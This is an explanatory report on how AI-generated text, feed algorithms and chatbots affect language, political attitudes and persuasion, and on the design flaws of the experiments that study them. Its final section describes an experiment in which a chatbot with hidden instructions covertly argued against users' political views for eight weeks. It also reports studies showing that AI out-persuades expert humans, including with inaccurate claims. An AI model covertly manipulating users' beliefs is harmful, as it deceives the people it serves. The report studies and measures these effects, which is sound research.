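For the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from January 2019 to August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with less than 5 a year in the two years before.

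Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but its headline figure for July 2026 was only about 10%, as reported in The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew covered only English pages, which should have made its figure higher, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Pew's figure is probably lower partly because it included only pages with strong signs of AI authorship and was not corrected for detector errors, while Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that AI had only edited. The confidence interval around the 24% estimate is less than two percentage points wide, so the choice of what to count affects the result far more than chance does.

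### From writing to speech

An AI-favoured word in a published paper may have come straight from the AI, so it doesn't show that the author's own language has changed. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. The paper's latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, selected with a program that detects spontaneous conversation.

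To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The combined frequency of these words had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT came out. In months 13 to 18 after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected from the synthetic control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

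Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis using dates well before ChatGPT, they found no such rise. This is evidence against the explanation that the words were already becoming more common and ChatGPT merely picked them up.

The podcasts link the change to ChatGPT's release but can't show how it reached the speakers. They may have used the chatbot, read text it had written, or picked up the word from a colleague. The comparison also assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect how often people used the control words, and the researchers say they can't fully rule out this kind of interference.

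An experiment with 496 people tested whether a chatbot's word choices carry over into people's later speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was randomly assigned one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

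The chatbot caused this difference, but the experiment took place in one session, so it doesn't show that the habit lasts. People also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as comparable in size to what studies of human conversation have found. But a single chatbot can pass the same word choices to hundreds of millions of people at once.

### Whether writing becomes more alike

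If many people take their words from one source, their writing may become more alike. This effect exists only across texts, so an auditor can see it only by comparing them.

Two studies found more signs of AI use in texts that closely resembled others. Liang and colleagues first found this pattern among reviews of the same paper. In their 2025 study of scientific papers, they split computer science abstracts into two halves by how closely each resembled its nearest neighbour. The estimated share of AI-modified sentences was 23.0% in the more similar half and 18.7% in the other. AI may have made these abstracts alike, or researchers in crowded fields may both write about similar things and use AI to save time. A further check in the 2025 study slightly favours the first explanation. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally similar to work from 2022, but the gap between them was larger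 when they were compared with work from 2023.

Experiments can separate the two explanations by deciding who gets AI help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, summarises three of them. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with a model's help varied less between authors. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues saw the same convergence when people used a language model to come up with ideas.

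Later results are more mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that access to AI left detectable traces in students' essays but did not make the essays more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI raised quality and made some features of the essays more uniform, but made their perspectives more varied. Giving the same model a more specific prompt reversed the effect on depth of argument. That study did not look at students working with an AI over several turns, so its results are better evidence about the prompts than about classroom use. Together, the experiments suggest that convergence is real but depends on the task and on how people use the AI. They cannot show how much more alike the world's writing has become.

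Vocabulary in science has converged. Holzwarth and colleagues tracked a fixed list of words that AI uses especially often. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of them, compared with 79% from other countries. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Some authors may have lost a distinctive style, but many others may no longer be at a disadvantage for writing in a second language.

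### When the signature fades

All of these estimates need a baseline of human writing from before the AI. That period ended in 2022, and projections from it become less reliable each year. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own figures show how sensitive an estimate can be to the projection. The share of papers containing at least one word from their fixed list rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, from which they estimate that AI helped with 68% of the 2025 papers. This implies that about 84% would have contained one of the words without AI. If the true figure had been 90%, because people had started to use the words themselves, the estimate would fall to 50%.

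The podcast study shows that people adopt AI-associated words, and an excess-word count would wrongly attribute all of that to direct AI use. Writers also avoid these words. According to Geng and Trotta, "delve" and "intricate" became less common in abstracts soon after researchers publicly identified them as AI words in March and April 2024, while "significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. They conclude that common words make better markers because authors don't think to remove them. Holzwarth and colleagues think that adoption and avoidance both matter less than direct AI editing, but they can't say which of the two has the larger effect.

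The models also change. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, most users had the same model, GPT-3.5, which overused certain words unusually strongly. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 uses "delve" much less. In the podcasts they studied, the word peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology. An auditor who looked only at "delve" in 2026 might conclude that AI's influence on speech had ended, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. People now also use models from several companies, so even a clear change in language would be hard to trace to one of them.

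Even a good estimate of AI's share would not show whether anyone is better or worse off. Liang and colleagues explicitly make no judgement about whether using AI for peer review is good or bad. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who use AI produce more manuscripts and that AI lowers barriers for non-native English speakers. But they also found that complex language, which readers used to take as a sign of good work, is becoming an unreliable guide to quality.

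An auditor looking for harm has to measure it directly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does this for references to papers that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. Scientists also made mistakes in their references before ChatGPT, so the study counts only the references beyond the expected number that match no known paper. It estimates that four collections of scientific papers contain 146,932 invented citations from 2025 alone. This method doesn't depend on which words models overuse, so it should keep working even if they stop overusing words like "delve".

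## Switching social media algorithms on and off

A randomised experiment can measure how an AI system affects its users' beliefs, whereas word counts only show how language changed after the system arrived. Some of the largest such experiments have tested the algorithms that choose and order the posts in social media feeds. Researchers can compare people who have the algorithm switched on with people who have it switched off, who usually see a *chronological feed*, which puts the newest posts first.

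One team studied the effects of switching social media algorithms on and off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and another did so on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023. The first team found no detectable change in political attitudes. The second found a change, but only among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, placed survey invitations at the top of American users' feeds. Participants agreed to answer up to five surveys and share their activity on the platform. They were randomly assigned to either keep the normal algorithm or get a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election.

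Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, led the study with other academics and researchers from Meta. It included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta paid for the research but had agreed to reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings.

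Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* reproduces the researchers' press release, which reports that participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, the switch also increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%.

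According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation and political knowledge. They measured both disagreement on issues and *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Neither changed significantly, and neither did political knowledge or turnout.

Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, but their attitudes did not measurably change. Another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for users in a sample of 23,377, and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

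Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested possible reasons. Three months may have been too short, people had already lived with these platforms for years, and they also got information elsewhere. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said there was little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. The experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, because they tested a few changes to the feed over three months, not the effect of having social media at all.

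### A control group that changed during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues made a more specific criticism of the study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They pointed out that while the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group was therefore using an unusual version of the algorithm, and the published study did not report this.

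Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day on 3 November. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some of that difference may have come from the emergency measures.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the measures caused the whole 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. Without the measures it would have had about 78 (59 divided by 0.76), or 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

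That probably overstates the correction. The experiment had been running for almost six weeks by election day, and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) adds that Meta withdrew some of the measures around the beginning of December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. The full list is not public, so outsiders can't calculate a better correction.

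Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge the original paper's warning that a different ranking system might give different results.

Users were still randomly assigned to feeds despite the emergency changes, but the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had partly cleaned up for an election. It is therefore weaker evidence about the algorithm people use in a normal month. An auditor would need a dated record of every relevant change to tell which version of the algorithm a study tested. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers registered their plans in advance, while platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was under study could change its algorithm to make its product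 look better for a few months.

Another result from the project, published in July 2026, has the same problem. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the researchers studied nearly 16,000 users and, for half of them, removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but the researchers detected no change in any of the ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims. The intervention was small, affecting about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and the emergency measures had already reduced such content for everyone.

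Nobody can repeat these experiments under the same conditions. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls the Instagram study "already historical", because the researchers ran it in 2020 and published it in 2023. In April 2025 Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so the intervention in the newest study is no longer possible there. Auditors of chatbots have even less time, since a developer may replace a model several times before a study of it is published.

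### Switching in both directions on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that didn't need the company's permission, because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer. About 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

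Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 76% had been using the algorithm beforehand and 24% the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore produced four groups: people who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched the algorithm on, people who kept it on and people who switched it off. The Meta study had tested only switching the algorithm off.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Their views moved by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policies and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on either measure.

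These are the percentages in each group at the end:

| Group | People | Republican policy priorities | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on chronological feed | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched algorithm on | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Kept algorithm on | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched algorithm off | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

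Only the first group gave clearly different answers. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like people who had used it all along, and so did people who had switched it off. This is what one would expect if the algorithm changes people's views fairly quickly and the change lasts. But people were not randomly assigned to the feed they used before the study, so comparing the top two rows with the bottom two gives weaker evidence than comparing the rows within each pair.

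A lack of data can't easily explain why switching off had no effect. The comparison for switching off included three times as many people as the one for switching on, and its estimated effect on the overall index was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction. If switching off had undone a shift of 0.12 SD, the study would almost certainly have detected it.

The evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect is good but not overwhelming. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers looked at many outcomes, although the combined index guards against selecting a few chance results. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to test differences between subgroups reliably.

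Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. The X and Meta studies agree on this. The X study found its effects in opinions on policy and current events, which may be easier to change in seven weeks than loyalty to a party. The X study therefore doesn't show that Guess and colleagues would have found more polarisation if they had switched the algorithm on.

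### The accounts people kept following

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model then classified the posts. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 27% more posts from political activists. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

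Gauthier and colleagues also collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. As a result, if they opened the chronological "Following" tab, they would find 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

The algorithm shows people accounts they don't yet follow, and they start following some of them. A chronological feed keeps showing those accounts after the algorithm is switched off, which could explain why switching it off made so little difference. People who switched it off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts they followed.

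The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Only about 10% of the people who started on the algorithm followed any account that the researchers classified as conservative, so for most people something else must explain the lack of change. They may have kept opinions they had already formed. The study also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. Adjusting for the measured differences did not change the results.

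Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm favours posts that attract attention, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. The shift does not show that X set out to make its users more conservative, and its direction could be different in another country or year.

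### What taking a system away cannot measure

An experiment that takes a system away measures what happens when people stop using it. This matches the effect of having used the system only if that effect disappears when the system is removed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. If researchers stopped long-time users from practising for a week, their fluency would hardly change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

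This is called *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose years of using a platform have shifted an attitude by 0.3 SD, and half of this shift would fade after two years without the platform. After three months, only about 8% of it, or 0.025 SD, would have faded. By Lehr's formula, an experiment with 11,500 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.037 SD. Even a study about as large as the Facebook one would therefore probably detect no effect, although the platform had changed its users a good deal.

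Withdrawal can also have effects of its own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short social media studies to a two-week study of people who quit smoking. The participants would become irritable and gain weight. Researchers might conclude that smoking improves mood and prevents weight gain, because the study would end long before the benefits of quitting appeared.

Experiments in which people leave a platform completely have had mixed results. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite another deactivation study in which hostility towards other groups increased. In the Meta project's deactivation experiment, some participants left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. The researchers estimated a shift of 2.6% in voting, away from Trump, but it was not significant after they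 corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation may have more effect than switching off the algorithm because it also removes the accounts people follow.

The better test is to recruit people who have not yet used the system and give it to some of them at random, but such people are hard to find once a product is popular. Even the X users who preferred the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one, since it was the default. People who have never used a chatbot are becoming hard to find too. Paying regular users to give up a chatbot for a month can show what they miss or regain in that month, but not how the chatbot changed them over the previous two years.

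### Re-ranking posts without the company

The X experiment could compare only the two feeds that X offered. Researchers usually need a company's cooperation to test a change it does not offer, and they rarely get it, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for cooperation by using a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025.

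The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile or antidemocratic if it contained at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

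The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. For the first three days, the extension left every feed unchanged. In one experiment, it then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, so that they saw about 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts to some people's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Because the researchers could not search all of X for posts to add, they took them from other participants' feeds.

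Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the first experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In the second, people who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Both intervals come close to zero, but it is reassuring that the effects were opposite and similar in size.

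The effects on mood were shorter-lived. In small surveys that the extension placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference. That survey took place only a day after the experiment ended, so the warmer feelings towards the other party may also have faded later.

This method lets an auditor change one kind of content without changing the rest. Switching the whole X algorithm on or off changes the overall mix of content, including the amount of news and entertainment, which may help explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. Participants were also unlikely to adjust their answers to please the researchers, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

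The extension only worked in desktop browsers, so the researchers told participants not to use X on their phones. It could reorder the posts X sent but had no access to those X left out. It also made the feed take about three seconds longer to load at first, although this delay was the same in every group. An auditor could use a similar extension to filter or rewrite a chatbot's replies, though again only in a browser.

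### When the groups affect each other

All these experiments compared individuals who share a platform with everyone else. The experiments are therefore open to interference, since a feed that changes what one person posts also changes what people in the other group see. This interference can hide even a large effect.

Suppose an algorithm makes its users more hostile to the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the algorithm, everyone scores 50. Using it adds only 1 point directly. But users also write angrier posts, which their friends read, and this adds up to 8 points depending on how many of a person's friends have the algorithm:

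score = 50 + 1 (if the person has the algorithm) + 8 × (share of friends who have it)

A company now tests the algorithm on a random half of its users. In both groups, about half of each person's friends have it, which adds 4 points for everyone:

| Who has the algorithm | Users with it | Users without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50 | – |
| A random half | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| Everybody | 59 | – | – |

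The experiment finds a difference of 1 point, although both groups have moved by at least 4 points. If the company gives the algorithm to everyone, the total effect is 9 points. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the 1-point difference more precise.

In the Meta study, almost everybody outside the experiment still had the algorithm. The 23,000 participants on Facebook were about 1 in 10,000 of the platform's adult US accounts. In the example, a person who switched to a chronological feed under those conditions would drop from 59 to 58, because nearly all of their friends would keep posting as before.

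Guess and colleagues recognised this limitation. As Iyer summarises it, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm had shaped. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the algorithm may also affect what people write, since rewarding some kinds of posts encourages users to produce more of them, and that the Meta study could not capture this effect.

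Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a new ranking system gives each treated user's posts 10 extra views, all taken from the posts of untreated users. The experiment would show a gap of 20 views between the two groups, even though nobody would gain any views if everyone got the new system.

The effect also doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of people treated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine an experiment that raises the demand for electricity at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If the researchers raise demand at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations. Neither experiment shows a difference between the groups, even though high demand causes blackouts.

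Interference is probably weaker for chatbots than for social networks, since most conversations with a chatbot are private. But people repeat its advice to friends, send messages it has written and, as the podcast study found, pick up its vocabulary. An experiment on individual users could miss effects that spread from one person to another.

### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to randomise whole communities. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that an experiment can avoid interference only if everyone in a person's network gets the same treatment, and they knew of no social media experiment that had done this. In practice, some friends always live elsewhere. Suppose 80% of each person's friends live in the same town, and a random half of the towns get the algorithm in the example above. People in treated towns then have 90% of their friends on the algorithm, compared with 10%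 for people in untreated towns. The measured difference is 7.4 points, much closer to the true 9.

The cost is a much larger sample. People in the same town resemble each other, so 1,000 people from one town provide less information than 1,000 people from all over the country. Statisticians multiply the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each community and ρ is the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between communities. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, an experiment needs 11 times as many people. An effect of 0.1 SD would then take about 18 towns in each group, and an effect of 0.03 SD about 195. Measuring more people in each town barely helps, because the number of towns is what matters.

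Finding suitable communities is also difficult because a chatbot company, unlike a social media company, usually doesn't know who its users' friends are. Schools or workplaces that are about to buy a chatbot for everyone would be easier to randomise, although the results might not apply to people who use one at home.

A company can also release a product in stages, for example in 20 regions, two each month, in random order. For several months, some regions have the product and others don't, so an auditor can compare them. This comparison captures effects that spread within a region and measures the effect of switching the product on, not of taking it away. Companies often release products gradually anyway, so randomizing the order may add little work.

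The main limitation is that the comparison ends after nine months, when the last regions get the product, so the experiment can't properly measure an effect that takes two years to develop. Extending the release to three years would help, but users in the late regions would have to wait for the product while competitors kept releasing theirs. With only 20 regions, the experiment would also miss small effects. An auditor needs to be particularly careful when comparing late regions with early ones, because the effect in the early regions may still be growing.

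To measure slow effects, a company can keep a *long-term holdout group*, a random sample of users who don't get the product, or who stay on an older version, for a year or more. On a service with 10 million users, even a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. If researchers could measure the outcome for everyone, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.009 SD. To avoid the problem with withdrawal, the company would have to choose the group before its members had used the product.

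A holdout of scattered individuals does not remove interference, because its members still live among people who have the product. Withholding the product from whole communities would deal with both problems, but the experiment would need many more people and more time. The company also has to maintain an old version, fix its security faults and stop the holdout group from getting the new one through other accounts. Some of the group will leave for a competitor, which can unbalance the groups being compared.

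The company may also find it hard to continue the experiment. If early results suggest the product is harmful, the company should withdraw it from everyone outside the holdout group. If they suggest it is beneficial, the holdout group has a good reason to demand it. In either case, the experiment may end before anyone can measure the slow effects it was meant to find.

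## Eight weeks of covert political persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot that people use every day already has an audience. If its developer or someone else gave it a political aim, it could slip arguments into ordinary conversations for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether this would change people's political views. They built their own chatbot, so they could give it hidden instructions without a company's cooperation.

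The experiment lasted eight weeks and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got an unmodified chatbot. The third also got the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 SD in the direction the chatbot argued, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which researchers assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have one.

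### What AI achieves in the laboratory

In the experiments that Velez and colleagues have in mind, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. The researchers compare the change in their ratings with that of a control group.

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. More than 42,000 people took part, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with 6 or 7 points for reading a 200-word message by the same AI. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

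AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a *Nature* study from the same year in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the shifts reached 10 points, and about one person in ten changed their stated voting intention, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and that the study didn't measure how anyone voted.

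Newer models do better than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told which kind of partner they had. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. These are the results for opinions on British policies:

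| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

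The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

The advantage extended to behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on opinions and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information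 are less effective at getting people to act.

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

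### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

The covert chatbot and the open persuader were tested on people from the same pool, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD can't be due to one study having more stubborn participants than another. People were randomly assigned to groups, and the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

Secrecy itself is an unlikely explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Some participants were warned that the AI would try to persuade them. Their beliefs still fell by 9.1 points on average, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments greatly weakened it. The study tested conspiracy theories rather than economic policies, but it suggests that persuasion depends on how much argument a person hears, whether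 or not the persuader admits its purpose.

In a persuasion experiment, a participant agrees to spend about ten minutes on one political question and gets dozens of claims about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a household budget might mention a tax policy once, and a chatbot covertly persuading them could add only a sentence or two before they noticed something odd. Over eight weeks, that might add up to fewer arguments than a single open conversation contains.

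*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept". A person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, but outside the laboratory this is the expensive step. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. AI is therefore cheaper, but by much less than its near-zero running cost might suggest.

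Much of the effect can disappear at the first step, getting voters to reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. If each voter who replied had moved by 10 points, as in the laboratory, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points. If 40% of that remained a month later, it would have been 0.07 points.

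Exposure is a convincing explanation of the gap, but the comparison also favours the open conversation, which came last. Its effect probably had little time to fade before the researchers measured it. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, only about 0.05 SD of the original 0.36 would remain several months later. The covert effect would also fade once the chatbot stopped arguing, but a covert chatbot could keep arguing.

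### What the experiment could have detected

If the 3,160 people were split equally into three groups, each group would have about 1,050. By Lehr's formula, an experiment comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect an effect as small as 4/√1,050, or 0.12 SD. The observed effect, 0.034 SD, is less than a third of that.

The experiment was probably more sensitive than this, because the chatbot needed to know each person's view in advance in order to argue against it. If researchers know what people thought at the start, they can measure the change in each person and ignore most of the variation between people. The smallest detectable effect then shrinks by a factor of

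√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.6, and the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.07 SD.

| | Without earlier answers | With earlier answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD | 12% | 26% |
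| Approximate 95% range around an estimate of 0.034 SD | −0.05 to 0.12 SD | −0.02 to 0.09 SD |
| People needed per group to detect 0.034 SD | 13,800 | 5,000 |

Under these assumptions, the covert chatbot may have had no effect, or an effect two or three times as large as the estimate. The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion on this policy was much weaker than an open conversation, but it gives little reason to conclude that the effect was too small to matter. The top of the wider range, 0.12 SD, is as large as the shift Gauthier and colleagues found when people switched on X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks.

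The 0.034 SD average also depends on how many people talked about the policy. A randomised comparison normally averages over everyone in a group, including people who never raised the topic and so never encountered the persuasion. If a third of the group raised it, an average of 0.034 SD would mean an effect of about 0.10 SD on them and none on the rest. An auditor needs the average over everyone to measure a hidden instruction's effect in ordinary use, but that effect could be larger in the month before a referendum on the policy, when many more people would ask about it.

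### A small shift in one direction

One percentage point is not small for a political campaign. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign ads moved people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 points, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Campaigns still buy ads, and according to Tadepalli, they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ones alone in the 2026 midterms.

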